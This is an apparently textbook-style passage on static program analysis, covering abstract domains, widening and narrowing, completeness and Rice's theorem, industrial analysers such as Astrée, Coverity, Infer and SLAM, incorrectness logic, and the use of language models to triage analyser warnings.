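In the interval domain, the analyser replaces each set of numbers with a range. Two maps connect sets and ranges. The abstraction map α takes a set to the smallest range that contains it, so α({1, 3, 7}) = [1, 7]. The concretisation map γ takes a range to the set of numbers it stands for, so γ([1, 7]) contains all seven numbers from 1 to 7, four of which were not in the original set. For any set S and range a,

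α(S) lies within a exactly when S is a subset of γ(a).

Two maps with this property form a Galois connection.

Each statement then needs an abstract version that works on ranges. If a statement has the exact effect f, the best abstract version takes a range a to α(f(γ(a))). It expands the range into a set, applies the statement to every member, and takes the smallest range that contains the results. For `x = x + 1` this turns [a, b] into [a + 1, b + 1]. The test `x < 100` cuts [0, ∞) down to [0, 99]. Where two paths through the program meet, the analyser takes the smallest range that contains both of their ranges. Since γ(a) may be infinite, the formula can't always be computed directly, but for intervals and simple arithmetic the rules are easy to find. A range that contains the best one is also acceptable.

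Some useful domains have no abstraction map. Cousot and colleagues mention convex polyhedra, which generalise convex polygons to many dimensions. A disc has no smallest polygon around it, because we can always cut off a corner to get a smaller one. An analyser for such a domain uses only γ, which is enough for soundness.

To see why, suppose the analyser has found a range I such that applying the abstract version of the equation's right-hand side to I gives a result within I. Then γ(I) contains 0, and a pass through the loop takes any member that satisfies the loop test to a member of γ(I), so no run of the program can leave γ(I). The closed sets in the proof of S(5) work in the same way. I doesn't have to be the smallest such range, so the analyser may enlarge its ranges whenever that helps it to finish.

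The guarantee holds only if the analyser describes the effect of each statement correctly. On real hardware, adding 1 to the largest integer that fits gives a wrong result, often a negative one. An analyser that ignores this is sound for ideal arithmetic but not for the machine.

### Widening and narrowing

If the analyser repeats the calculation with ranges, it gets [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on, and needs as many rounds as before. To finish sooner, it uses widening, which compares each new range with the previous one and sets any bound that has moved outwards to infinity. A narrowing step may then recover some of the lost precision.

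| Step | Range at the test | How the analyser gets it |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | [0, 0] | From `x = 0` |
| One pass | [0, 1] | [0, 0] passes the test and becomes [1, 1], which joins [0, 0] |
| Widening | [0, ∞) | The upper bound moved from 0 to 1, so it becomes infinite |
| Check | [0, ∞) | The test leaves [0, 99], adding 1 gives [1, 100], and joining [0, 0] gives [0, 100], which lies within [0, ∞) |
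| Narrowing | [0, 100] | The result of the check replaces the infinite bound |
| Second check | [0, 100] | The same calculation gives [0, 100] again |

The program leaves the loop only when x is at least 100. The only number in [0, 100] that meets this condition is 100, so the analyser has proved that x = 100 at the end. Without narrowing, it would have proved only that x is at least 100.

Narrowing is sound because any value that reaches the test is either 0 or the result of one pass from a value in [0, ∞), and the check showed that all such values lie in [0, 100].

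The analysis always stops because widening can send each bound to infinity only once. *Taking out the Toxic Trash* (2025), a paper on recovering lost precision, describes the classic form of narrowing, which improves only infinite bounds. Each bound therefore changes at most once in that phase too, so the number of rounds doesn't depend on whether the limit in the program is a hundred or a billion.

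### What widening costs

Narrowing does not always recover what widening loses. Monniaux and Seidl (2026), in *Max-Policy Iteration, Revisited*, give an example that, with a limit of 100, amounts to this:

```
x = 0
repeat forever:
    if a coin lands heads:
        if x < 100, add 1 to x
        otherwise, halve x
```

Here x never exceeds 100, and the range [0, 100] is enough to prove it. Widening again gives [0, ∞). But x does not change when the coin lands tails, so all of [0, ∞) flows back to the start of the loop and narrowing cannot reduce it. If the programmer wants to check that x stays below 1,000, the analyser raises a false alarm, even though the domain contains a range that would prove it.

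Widening can also make the results erratic. In an example from Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, an index i starts at 0, goes up by 1 from time to time, and returns to 0 when it passes 42. The loop also checks that i is below 1,000. Widening and narrowing give [0, 999], where the 999 comes from the check. Suppose instead that the analyser is told only that i starts somewhere between 0 and 42. One pass through the loop then gives [0, 42] again, so no widening takes place and the result is exact. Less information about the start has led to a better answer. (Monniaux adds that [0, 999] is too weak to prove the check, but it is strong enough, since every number in it is below 1,000.)

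There are ways to avoid widening. Monniaux and Seidl study max-policy iteration, a method with roots in game theory. In the coin example, the upper bound u at the top of the loop has to satisfy

u = max(0, u, min(u, 99) + 1, u/2),

with one term for the start of the program and one for each path through the loop. The method selects one term at a time and solves the simpler equation that results. It begins with u = 0. At that value the largest term is min(u, 99) + 1, which equals 1, so the method switches to the equation u = min(u, 99) + 1. Its only finite solution is 100. At u = 100 no term exceeds 100, so the method stops with the right answer.

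Each switch leads to a larger solution, so the method never returns to an earlier selection, and there are only finitely many selections. Earlier versions used optimisation software to solve the simpler equations. Monniaux and Seidl proved that for whole numbers and for floating-point numbers, the usual machine format for fractions, repeatedly evaluating these equations is enough. The result is always sound, and it is the smallest solution if each simpler equation has only one solution consistent with the values found so far.

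Even the smallest solution of the interval equations may be larger than the smallest interval containing the values the program produces. The next example has no loop, so it involves no widening.

### A false alarm

```
read x, a whole number from 0 to 10
y = x
d = x - y
if d is not 0, crash
```

This program never crashes. The interval analyser finds that x and y both lie in [0, 10]. For the subtraction, it has to allow for the smallest x with the largest y and the largest x with the smallest y, so it concludes that d lies in [−10, 10]. Because that range includes numbers other than 0, the analyser raises an alarm.

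After the second line, the program can be in 11 states, one for each value of x, and x equals y in all of them. The two intervals allow 121 pairs of values because they don't record that x and y are equal. This imprecision isn't caused by the rule for any individual statement, since each rule is as precise as intervals allow.

The zone domain, which also records differences between variables, removes the alarm. After `y = x`, it records x − y ≤ 0 and y − x ≤ 0. Together these imply that x − y = 0, so the analyser proves that the program never crashes.

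An analyser can store an element of the zone domain as a table that gives, for each ordered pair of variables, an upper limit on their difference. Adding limits gives new ones, so x − y ≤ 2 and y − z ≤ −3 imply x − z ≤ −1. If we draw the variables as points and the limits as lengths of arrows between them, the tightest limits are the shortest paths, which standard algorithms find. A loop of negative total length, such as x − y ≤ −1 with y − x ≤ 0, implies a contradiction, here 0 ≤ −1. No state satisfies these limits, so the program never reaches that point.

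### Intervals, octagons and polyhedra

Miné, in *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, extends this idea to sums. The domain stores each variable twice, as x and as −x, so x + y ≤ c becomes a limit on the difference between x and −y. With two variables, the shapes these constraints describe have at most eight sides, hence the name.

Miné's example is a random walk. A variable a starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at random, m times, and the program then uses it as an index into an array that runs from −m to m. Proving that the index is always within bounds requires the facts a ≤ m and −m ≤ a. Intervals cannot express these because the value of m is unknown during the analysis. The zone domain can express a − m ≤ 0, which bounds a difference, but not −a − m ≤ 0, which bounds a sum. The octagon domain can express both, and Miné's analyser finds them by establishing that a lies between −(i − 1) and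 i − 1 at the start of step i.

Polyhedra go further and allow any linear inequality among any number of variables. Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs introduced the polyhedra domain in 1978. Miné compares the costs roughly as follows:

| Domain | Facts it records | Cost for n variables |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | x ≤ c and x ≥ c | Memory and time proportional to n |
| Octagons | Also limits on x − y, x + y and −x − y | Memory n², time n³ |
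| Polyhedra | Any linear inequality, such as 2x + 3y − z ≤ c | In practice, exponential in n |

For a thousand variables, intervals need 2,000 bounds, while the octagon table has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns. Finding all its shortest paths takes about eight billion steps, and the analyser may have to repeat that at many points in the program. Polyhedra take even more computation because the usual algorithms also list each polyhedron's corners, and a box in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners.

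Tools apply the slower domains selectively. The analyser Astrée uses octagons instead of polyhedra, and *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* reports that the programs Astrée analysed still had too many variables to put into a single octagon. In *Fast polyhedra abstract domain*, Singh, Püschel and Vechev (2017) made polyhedra analysis between a hundred and a hundred thousand times faster on larger benchmarks by splitting the variables into groups that do not affect each other. In many cases their analysis took seconds where earlier software ran out of memory or hit a four-hour limit.

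Analysis with a richer domain can even miss facts that analysis with a simpler one finds. Monniaux describes a loop in which each pass either sets i to 0 and adds 1 to j, or sets i to 1 and j to 0. With intervals, the analyser finds that i is at most 1 if it waits one extra round before widening. With polyhedra, the states after n rounds form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, n). The slanted side moves in every round, so widening discards it however long the analyser waits, and the analyser loses the upper limit on i. In this case, a narrowing step would recover that limit.

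Zheng and Yao (2026), in *Analyzing the Analyzers*, measured how much precision the richer domains add. For each of 2,006 formulas that two analysis tools had generated from benchmark programs, they computed the best description in each domain and the share of states in that description that satisfied the formula. The average share was 76.1% for intervals, 76.6% for zones and 77.2% for octagons. It was 85.7% for a domain that ignores relations between variables and records which binary digits of each variable must be 0 or 1. Computing the best octagon took 18 seconds on average, against a twentieth of a second for intervals, although the typical octagon took a quarter of a second.

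These figures suggest that the precision octagons add often doesn't justify the extra computation, but the figures count states rather than proofs. A description that includes very few false states still causes a false alarm if one of them is bad. Zheng and Yao also left out 1,094 of their original 3,100 formulas because counting took too long, and those may have more complicated relations.

### When a domain loses nothing

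For some calculations, an abstraction loses nothing that we need for the answer. For example, to find the last digit of a long calculation that only adds and multiplies whole numbers, we can keep only the last digit at every step. This gives the same digit as doing the whole calculation and then taking the last digit of the result, so the abstraction is complete for this calculation.

In symbols, a domain is complete for a function f on a set of inputs S if

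α(f(γ(α(S)))) = α(f(S)).

The left-hand side approximates the inputs by an element of the domain before applying f, and the right-hand side applies f to the exact inputs. If the two sides are equal, approximating the inputs first loses no precision in the result. Intervals are complete for `x = x + 1` on any set, because adding 1 shifts the smallest interval containing the set by 1. They are not complete for the subtraction in the false alarm, where S is the set of 11 pairs in which x equals y. Applying the subtraction to S gives only 0, but approximating S by intervals first gives [−10, 10].

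If we replace the middle two lines of that program with `d = 0`, it still never crashes, but the alarm disappears. Precision therefore depends on how the code is written as well as on the function it computes, so a programmer can sometimes remove an alarm by rewriting the program instead of changing the analyser.

Completeness is possible for some practical problems. Monniaux describes an analysis of processor caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used blocks of data. The analysis assumes that when the cache is full, a new block replaces the one that has gone unused the longest. Some processors follow this rule, but cheaper approximations of it are more common, and they behave very differently under analysis. In a cache with four places that follows the rule, the analysis can determine whether block a is still present by recording which other blocks the program has used since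 it last used a. Once there are four, a is no longer in the cache. The order and contents of those blocks don't affect the answer, so the analysis can ignore them and still be complete.

The analysis is exact only for a simplified model in which every branch can go either way. Suppose a program uses block a if a flag is set and block b otherwise, then does the same again with the flag unchanged. The second use always finds its block in the cache, but the model includes a run that uses a and then b. Tracking the flag and all other data exactly would make the problem undecidable.

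### Where the false alarms go

Switching from intervals to zones removed the false alarm about x − y. Each domain below fails to verify some correct program that another one can verify. In the first three programs, x is a whole number from 0 to 10.

| Program and fact to prove | Intervals | Zones | Octagons | Polyhedra | Known binary digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x, so x − y = 0 | Alarm | Proved | Proved | Proved | Alarm |
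| y = 10 − x, so x + y = 10 | Alarm | Alarm | Proved | Proved | Alarm |
| y = 2x, so y − 2x = 0 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Proved | Alarm |
| x is 0 or 10, so x is not 5 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Proved |

In the last row, any range or polyhedron that contains 0 and 10 also contains 5. In binary, 0 (0000) and 10 (1010) both end in 0, which rules out 5. An analyser can run several domains side by side and use each one's results to refine the others. If one domain shows that x lies in [0, 9] and another that x is even, then x lies in [0, 8]. The combination handles every program in the table, but more domains take more time, and by Rice's theorem for analysers some correct programs will still cause alarms.

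*Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) shows that the domain itself is one source of this loss. Suppose a program returns 7 on input 1 and runs forever on every other input. If it only ever receives 0 and 2, it never returns anything. But the smallest range containing 0 and 2 is [0, 2], which also contains 1, so a sound analysis that starts from that range has to allow for the output 7. The same construction works for any set of inputs that a domain cannot describe exactly, unless the domain's only element is "don't know". Adding instructions that do nothing gives infinitely many such programs for each domain.

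Whether a domain is complete for a program's function on a given set of inputs is a semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies to it. Carpenter and Giacobazzi conclude that no procedure can decide which programs a domain handles without loss, unless it is allowed to answer "don't know". Under mild conditions, no procedure can even confirm every case in which the domain is complete, or every case in which it isn't.

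They also prove that a procedure can list programs for which the domain is complete, so that every function computed by any complete program is also computed by a program on the list. In principle, programmers could therefore use only listed programs without giving up any of those functions. This does not help with existing programs, because a procedure that could always confirm that a program computes the same function as one on the list would also confirm every case of completeness, which is impossible.

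## Static analysers in use

Rice's theorem implies that any sound analyser that always stops will raise false alarms about some correct programs, but it doesn't determine whether anyone will ever write those programs. Astrée's developers eliminated the analyser's false alarms on flight-control software by restricting the programs it accepts. Other tools accept almost any code but miss bugs or sometimes give no answer.

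### Astrée and its family of programs

A group at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris that included Patrick and Radhia Cousot began building Astrée in November 2001. Astrée tries to prove that a C program never has a run-time error, such as dividing by zero, reading outside an array or computing a number too large to store. These are errors in any program, so nobody has to write a specification first.

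The developers designed Astrée for software that controls physical systems. In the family that *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* describes, every program has the same form:

```
set up the state variables
repeat forever:
    read the sensors
    compute the outputs and the new state
    write the outputs
    wait for the next clock tick
```

Another tool generates most of the code from control engineers' diagrams. The programs don't use recursion or request more memory while they run, and they use pointers only to pass variables to functions. Astrée rejects any program that contains a construct it doesn't support. The user also supplies the range of each sensor reading and a maximum number of clock ticks.

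The developers started from a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced some alarms to their causes, improved the analyser and ran it again. One improvement often removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms. On their main program, which has 132,000 lines, the number of alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions.

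Many of the improvements were specific to control software. A digital filter, for example, smooths a signal by computing each output from recent inputs and its own last two outputs. If we plot the last two outputs as a point in the plane, each step rotates the region of possible points and shrinks it slightly. The corners of a rotated rectangle still stick out of the original, so no range is stable, and octagons have the same problem. A suitable ellipse contains its rotated and shrunken copy, so the developers added a domain of ellipses. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) points out that a user could not have solved this by supplying the correct bounds on the outputs. An analyser that has only ranges cannot prove that the loop preserves those bounds.

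Rounding can also make a variable drift even if it stays bounded in exact arithmetic. In one example, Astrée allows for growth of about one part in eight million on each tick. Over at most 3.6 million ticks, a value of 20 can grow to no more than about 30.7. Without a limit on the number of ticks, there would be no bound.

Astrée applies octagons only to small groups of variables that appear together in the code. On the main program it used 2,600 octagons with about four variables each, and 400 of them improved the result. Rerunning the analysis with only those 400 cut the time from 100 minutes to 40.

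According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 has no run-time errors. Analysing its 132,000 lines took an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary PC. By 2005, Cousot and colleagues had reported no false alarms on programs of 70,000, 226,000 and 400,000 lines, the largest of which took just under twelve hours to analyse.

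Raising no false alarms is much better than raising very few. If an analyser raises false alarms on 1% of the operations in a program with 100,000 operations, somebody has to examine 1,000 alarms. The developers estimated that a 5% rate on a few hundred thousand lines would require several person-years of manual proofs.

Astrée's family of programs is infinite, so its success on some members doesn't guarantee success on the next.

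### Astrée in the hands of Airbus engineers

Delmas and Souyris report in *Astrée* that engineers at Airbus, who had not built the tool, applied it to a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms.

Many of the alarms came from one small piece of code that the program used repeatedly. Each use made the computed range of a variable hundreds of times wider, until the analyser could no longer rule out an overflow. The engineers could not fix this themselves. Astrée's developers found that the analyser was widening too often and added an option to widen less often, which left 327 alarms.

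Many of the remaining alarms concerned a function that estimates values between the entries of a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. Astrée had merged all the positions in the table, so it could not exclude a difference of zero. The engineers inserted an instruction for Astrée to analyse each position separately, which left 11 alarms.

At least one of those alarms was real. The program checked that two hardware readings were large enough, but it read the hardware again before dividing by their sum, and by then both readings could be zero. Delmas and Souyris report that the engineers eventually eliminated all the alarms.

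They had to investigate every alarm because Astrée assumes, after raising one, that the error did not happen, so one real error can hide others. Suppose a program may write outside an array and then divides by x. The stray write could set x to 0, but Astrée continues only with the runs in which the write was valid, so it raises no alarm about the division.

The proof also depends on how the engineers prepared the code for the tool. For instance, they replaced the sine function with one that returns an unknown number between −1 and 1, and they rewrote or removed some assembly code.

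Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make the analyser too imprecise again, and that the analyser's makers must then adapt it. Flight-control programs have also grown quickly. Cousot (2007) gives their size as 20,000 lines for the A220, 130,000 to 250,000 for versions of the A340, and a million for the A380.

Software outside the family is much harder to analyse. A successor, AstréeA, analyses programs in which several tasks run at once under an operating system. Airbus supplied one such program, with 1.6 million lines. According to the French research agency ANR, AstréeA could analyse all of it after four years of work, but with many alarms.

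### Coverity and the cost of a false alarm

Most companies can't restrict their programmers to one family of programs. Coverity, which turned a university research tool into a product in 2002, sold an analyser for whatever code its customers had. By the end of 2009 it had about 700 customers, with more than a billion lines of code among them. Bessey, Block and colleagues explain in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010) that they gave up soundness deliberately. The tool tries to find as many errors as it can, and it may skip a function or an entire file that is hard to analyse.

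In the experience of Coverity's developers, a tool gets into trouble once more than 30% of its reports are false. People start to ignore it, and real bugs get lost among the false reports. Users who have lost trust then dismiss complicated reports without studying them, which lowers their trust further. Coverity aimed for less than 20% false reports in its established checks, and when it had to choose, it usually preferred fewer false alarms to finding more bugs.

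People tend to dismiss a static analyser if its first three or so reports are false. An obviously silly false alarm is also worse than a subtle one, because it embarrasses whoever persuaded the company to buy the tool.

Users sometimes misjudge reports, however. One programmer rejected a report about a write just past the end of an array, wrongly claiming that the C standard allows it. Since users label reports they don't understand as false, Coverity dropped some checks that worked. For many years it did not report errors in the timing of parallel tasks, because they were easier to find than to explain. Engineers could make the analysis that suppresses false alarms as sophisticated as they liked, since users did not have to understand it.

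Improving the tool could cause trouble too. One company had fixed about 1,200 of the 2,400 errors that version 2.4 found. It then installed version 3.6, which reported 3,600 errors, and the manager in charge was furious. Coverity tried to keep changes in the results below 5% per release. It therefore ruled out random methods and used time limits only as a last resort.

Bessey and colleagues conclude that a tool with these limitations will still find serious errors in any large body of code. One of their best finds was in the X Window System, the standard graphics software on Unix. A programmer had left out a pair of brackets, so a security test compared a function's address with zero instead of calling the function. As a result, any local user could take control of the machine. The check that found this error was an exercise written by an engineer to get to know the tool.

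### Infer and the moment of the warning

Infer, an analyser that Facebook runs on its mobile apps and some of its server code, can also miss bugs. It computes a summary of what each procedure requires and may return, and reuses that summary wherever other code calls the procedure. It can therefore follow a bug through many procedures without analysing their combinations. In the encryption library OpenSSL, Infer found code that used a value without checking whether it was null, meaning that it referred to no memory. The null came from a procedure several calls further down.

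Summaries also let an analyser check a change without reanalysing the whole program. At first, though, Facebook ran Infer once a night on its entire Android app. The team picked out 20 to 30 problems and assigned them to suitable developers, who fixed almost none. Then Facebook had Infer comment on each change while colleagues were reviewing it, and developers fixed over 70% of the problems it reported. The analysis and its false-alarm rate, which the team put at under 20%, had not changed. In a later post, Facebook gave a fix rate of around 80%.

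The developers offered two explanations. Someone reviewing a change already has the code in mind, whereas a report about old code interrupts other work. A comment on a new change also usually reaches the person responsible for the problem, who may have left the company by the time someone reads about it in a nightly list.

A fix rate differs from the rate of true alarms, because developers may fix something harmless or ignore a real bug. Facebook's team used the fix rate because nobody could have judged every report on code that changes thousands of times a day.

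People tolerate more false alarms for some types of bug than for others. Facebook's security analyser, Zoncolan, checks whether data from outsiders can reach sensitive operations, and it follows every function that a call might lead to. Its main users are security engineers, who accept more false alarms because a missed vulnerability can do so much damage. It processes 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes. By 2019 it was catching 43% of the severe security bugs that Facebook found, and the company knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but had missed. That count is a minimum, because it includes only bugs that somebody found in another way.

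### Microsoft's driver checker

A third approach is to keep refining the analysis of a program until it gives a definite answer or takes too long. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier does this for device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware. In *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers*, Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2006) attribute 85% of crashes in Windows XP to bugs in drivers.

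The verifier checks a driver against rules about how it may use Windows. One rule concerns locks, which keep two tasks from using the same data at once. A driver must not acquire a lock it already holds or release one it doesn't hold. Consider this code:

```
if x > 0: acquire the lock
copy some data
if x > 0: release the lock
```

SLAM, the verifier's engine, first builds a simplified program that records only whether the driver holds the lock. Because the simplified program leaves out x, either test can be true or false. SLAM explores every possible run of this program and finds one that skips the first line and then releases the lock.

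SLAM next checks whether the real driver can take that path. The path requires x > 0 to be false at the first line and true at the third, but x doesn't change in between. The error is spurious, so SLAM makes the simplified program track whether x > 0 and tries again. This time no run breaks the rule. Every run of the driver is also a run of the simplified program, so the driver obeys the rule too.

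Each round rules out at least one spurious error in theory, but there may be infinitely many, so the process can go on forever. Microsoft stops it after 20 minutes. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* reports a test of 100 drivers against 80 rules, which gave a definite answer in over 97% of the 8,000 cases. During Windows 7 development, Microsoft's engineers ran the verifier after all their other tools, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. The largest driver in the test had only about 30,000 lines, and SLAM cannot handle programs with several hundred thousand lines.

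Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010), in *SLAM2*, report that a new version of the engine cut false alarms from 25.7% to under 4% on one class of drivers. These figures are hard to interpret because each is the sum of two percentages with different denominators. One is the share of checks that gave no useful result, and the other is the share of reported defects that were false. The underlying counts are clearer:

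| | Old engine, old rules | Old engine, new rules | New engine, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 4,692 | 5,727 | 5,727 |
| No useful result | 285 | 123 | 187 |
| Defects reported | 157 | 564 | 512 |
| Reported defects that were false | 31 | 51 | 2 |

With the new rules, the old engine reported a false defect or gave no useful result in 174 checks, and the new one did so in 189. The new engine's advantage is that almost every defect it reports is genuine.

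Some of the old engine's successes were also wrong. It had sometimes made the simplified program too restrictive, leaving out runs of the real driver, and so certified drivers it had not really verified. Ball and colleagues call this "a real but little acknowledged problem with verification tools". In 64 cases the old engine had certified the driver but the new one ran out of time or memory. Ball and colleagues had strong evidence that the old engine's proofs were faulty in this way, though they did not check each case.

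### Proving that programs stop

No tool can decide for every program whether it stops, but many loops stop for simple reasons. To prove that a loop ends, it is enough to find a whole number that falls on every pass and never goes below zero. Sometimes no single variable will do:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    either subtract 1 from x
    or subtract 1 from y and set x to any whole number
```

A single pass of this loop may raise x or leave y unchanged. But over any stretch of one or more passes, x falls if every pass takes the first option, and y falls otherwise. If the loop ran forever, Ramsey's theorem, a result in combinatorics, would imply an endless series of moments at which either x was lower each time or y was. Neither is possible, since both variables stay above zero.

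Microsoft's Terminator searches for arguments of this kind. It proposes a list of quantities, looks for a stretch of the program over which none of them falls, and uses any such stretch to find another quantity. In *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko describe a prover that can handle more than 20,000 lines of code with nested loops and pointers. In a separate paper (2006), they report using Terminator to check that drivers always return control to Windows. It found 8 bugs in 23 drivers, and its running time ranged from 5 seconds to 44 hours.

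In *Proof Pearl*, Hurd used a proof assistant to prove that a program stops if Terminator's analysis of it succeeds. The proof covers the method of analysis, so bugs in Microsoft's implementation could still lead to a wrong answer.

### Soundiness

Many tools fall between those like Astrée and those like Coverity. Researchers call them sound even though they ignore parts of the language. In 2015 Benjamin Livshits and colleagues published a manifesto defending such tools, which they called "soundy". A soundy analyser over-approximates most features of a language but leaves out a few that specialists know to be difficult. Every realistic tool they knew of for analysing whole programs deliberately made unsound choices.

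Reflection in Java is the usual example of a language feature that is hard to analyse soundly. A Java program can build a method's name as text, perhaps from a settings file, and then call that method. A sound analyser that cannot work out the text has to assume that the program might call almost any method, which can produce so many false alarms that the results are useless. Many analysers therefore ignore such calls. JavaScript programs can similarly run text as code.

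Livshits and colleagues accepted that analysers ignore some language features, but they wanted researchers to list those features and measure how much difference ignoring them makes. Without such a list, a reader may take "sound" literally and rely on the tool for code it has skipped. Astrée avoids this problem by rejecting programs that use unsupported features, which is practical only if programmers can do without them.

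### Incorrectness logic

A tool that looks for bugs doesn't need to consider every run. In 2019 Peter O'Hearn, one of the researchers behind Infer, published incorrectness logic, a formal system for proving that bugs are real. It reverses the logic for proving programs correct that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969.

A statement in Hoare logic consists of a condition P on the starting state, a piece of code, and a condition Q on the final state. It is true if every run that starts in P either ends in Q or never finishes. Q may include states that the code never reaches, so it is an over-approximation. In incorrectness logic, the statement is true if each state in Q can be reached by running the code from some state in P, so Q may leave out reachable states.

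In the last section's false alarm, an analyser that uses ranges concluded that d lies between −10 and 10, although d is always 0. That conclusion is true but weak in Hoare's logic, and false in incorrectness logic because the program cannot reach a state in which d is 3. The strongest true statement is that d can be 0, which gives no reason for an alarm.

Incorrectness logic also reverses Hoare logic's rules for simplifying an analysis. An analyser may ignore some paths but must not discard facts about the ones it keeps, whereas Hoare logic lets it discard facts about a state but requires it to cover every path. Like a bounded model checker, an analyser based on incorrectness logic can go through a loop three times, report any errors it reaches, and stop without finding an invariant.

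This approach suits semi-decidable properties such as "outputs 7 on some input". Given unlimited time, a tool that reports only real bugs could find every bug of that kind, but it could never certify every program that is free of them.

### Language models as program analysers

Since about 2023, researchers have combined static analysers with language models, which can read comments, guess what a function is for and assess warnings. In *IRIS*, Ziyang Li, Saikat Dutta and Mayur Naik (2025) used GPT-4 to identify which library functions bring in untrusted data and which are dangerous to pass such data to. CodeQL, a conventional analyser, then searched for paths from the first kind to the second, and GPT-4 was used again to assess whether each path was a real problem.

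Researchers tested a combination of CodeQL and GPT-4 on 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. It found 55, while CodeQL alone found 27. The average share of false reports fell only from about 90% to 85%. But this measure counts a report as false unless its path passes through code that the developers later fixed, so real problems that nobody had fixed also count as false. The researchers examined 50 reports by hand and judged that 27 might be exploitable. GPT-4 may have seen some of the vulnerabilities in training, since they were already public.

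Other researchers use a model only to sort an analyser's warnings. Haonan Li and colleagues (2025) tried this on Linux kernel warnings with a system called BugLens. Only 10% of the original warnings were real, compared with 72% of those left after the model's checks. In a 2026 study at the Chinese company Tencent, Xueying Du and colleagues collected 433 warnings, of which 328 were false. Methods that combined a model with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings and kept most of the real ones. They cost at most about 12 cents per warning, whereas a developer needed 10 to 20 minutes to check one.

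Rice's theorem still applies to these systems. A language model running on a computer is a program, so a tool that contains one and always gives an answer must be wrong about some programs. Models usually choose their words partly at random, but this does not remove the limit. Suppose a tool always stops and, for every program, gives the right answer with probability greater than one half. Another procedure could then add up the probabilities over all possible random choices and return the more likely answer. That procedure would decide the property, which is impossible. A tool with no time limit can avoid wrong answers, but then it will run forever on some programs.

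The theorem does not limit how well such a tool performs on the programs people write, so error rates like those at Tencent have to be measured. The rates also depend on the set of warnings used to measure them, and a model that does well on one company's code may do worse on another's.

The harm a model's mistakes can do depends on how the model is used. If it dismisses warnings from a sound analyser, the combination is no longer sound, because the model may dismiss a warning about a real error. It is safer for the model to suggest how to analyse the program, as the Airbus engineers did when they told Astrée to treat each position in a table separately. A bad suggestion of that kind wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof. The engineers also told Astrée that a sine lies between −1 and 1, which it assumed without checking. If a model supplies facts of that sort, something other than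 the model has to prove them.

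## Programs with bounded memory and time

Analysers approximate because no exact procedure works for every program in a Turing-complete language. Real programs run in a fixed amount of memory, and a simple exact procedure exists for them, but it usually takes far too long.

### Counting states

In a deterministic program, the current state fixes the next step. The state includes everything that can affect what happens next, such as the values of the variables, the position in the code and any stored input. If the state fits into b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ possible states. A program that has run for 2ᵇ steps without stopping must therefore have been in some state twice, so it will loop forever. We can decide whether it halts by running it for 2ᵇ steps and checking whether it has stopped.

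The procedure doesn't have to store the states it has seen, because a counter of about b bits is enough. Another method is to run two copies of the program, one twice as fast as the other. If the program loops, both copies will eventually be in the same state at the same time. This method finds a short loop quickly, however large b is.

A program that reads new input as it runs may have several possible next states. We can draw an arrow from each state to every state that may follow it, then search for a path to a bad state, such as one where the program is about to divide by zero. The search ends because there are finitely many states, and it never raises a false alarm.

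A program with 64 bits of state has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible states, and going through them all at a billion steps a second takes about 585 years. A program with one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. If every atom in the observable universe had been a computer running at that speed since the Big Bang, together they would have taken fewer than 10¹⁰⁷ steps. Halting is decidable for programs with a kilobyte of memory, but going through every possible state is not a feasible way to decide it.

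These numbers limit only the brute-force method. A program that counts from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then stops takes centuries to run, but a reader can tell from its text that it will stop. A cleverer general method might conceivably determine just as easily whether any given program stops.

### What a time limit costs

For time limits, we can prove that no such method exists. Suppose B(P, x, n) always determines correctly whether program P stops on input x within n steps, where n is written in binary. A variant of D, the program from the halting proof, shows how slow B must be:

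```
E(P):
    let L be the length of P
    if B(P, P, 2^L) returns "yes":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

Suppose E runs on its own text, which has length L. If E stopped within 2ᴸ steps, B would return "yes" and E would loop forever, which is a contradiction. So E does not stop within 2ᴸ steps, and B returns "no". But E stops as soon as it receives that answer, so B must have taken about 2ᴸ steps. B's input consisted of two copies of E's text and a number with L + 1 binary digits, about 3L symbols in total. We can make L as large as we like by adding comments to E, so B takes exponential time in the worst case.

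This argument is the idea behind the time hierarchy theorem, and it doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. It does depend on writing n in digits. If we write the limit as a row of n marks, simulating n steps takes only polynomial time. Programs that may branch show the same difference, as the first section mentioned, and so do limits on memory:

| Question about a program and an input | Limit as a row of marks | Limit in digits |
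|---|---|---|
| Does it halt within n steps? | Polynomial time | Provably exponential time |
| Does some branch halt within n steps? | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Does it halt using at most n bits of memory? | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |

Nobody has ruled out a polynomial-time procedure for either the PSPACE-complete problem or the NP-complete one. In particular, nobody has proved that deciding whether a program halts within a kilobyte of memory takes anywhere near 10²⁴⁶⁶ steps.

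### From programs to circuits

If we fix both the length of a program's input and the number of steps it may take, we can unroll the program into a Boolean circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates without loops. We can write out the function computed by a circuit with n input bits and one output bit as a table with 2ⁿ rows. Every semantic property of circuits is therefore decidable, and a scaled-down version of Rice's theorem would have to be about how much computation it takes to decide these properties.

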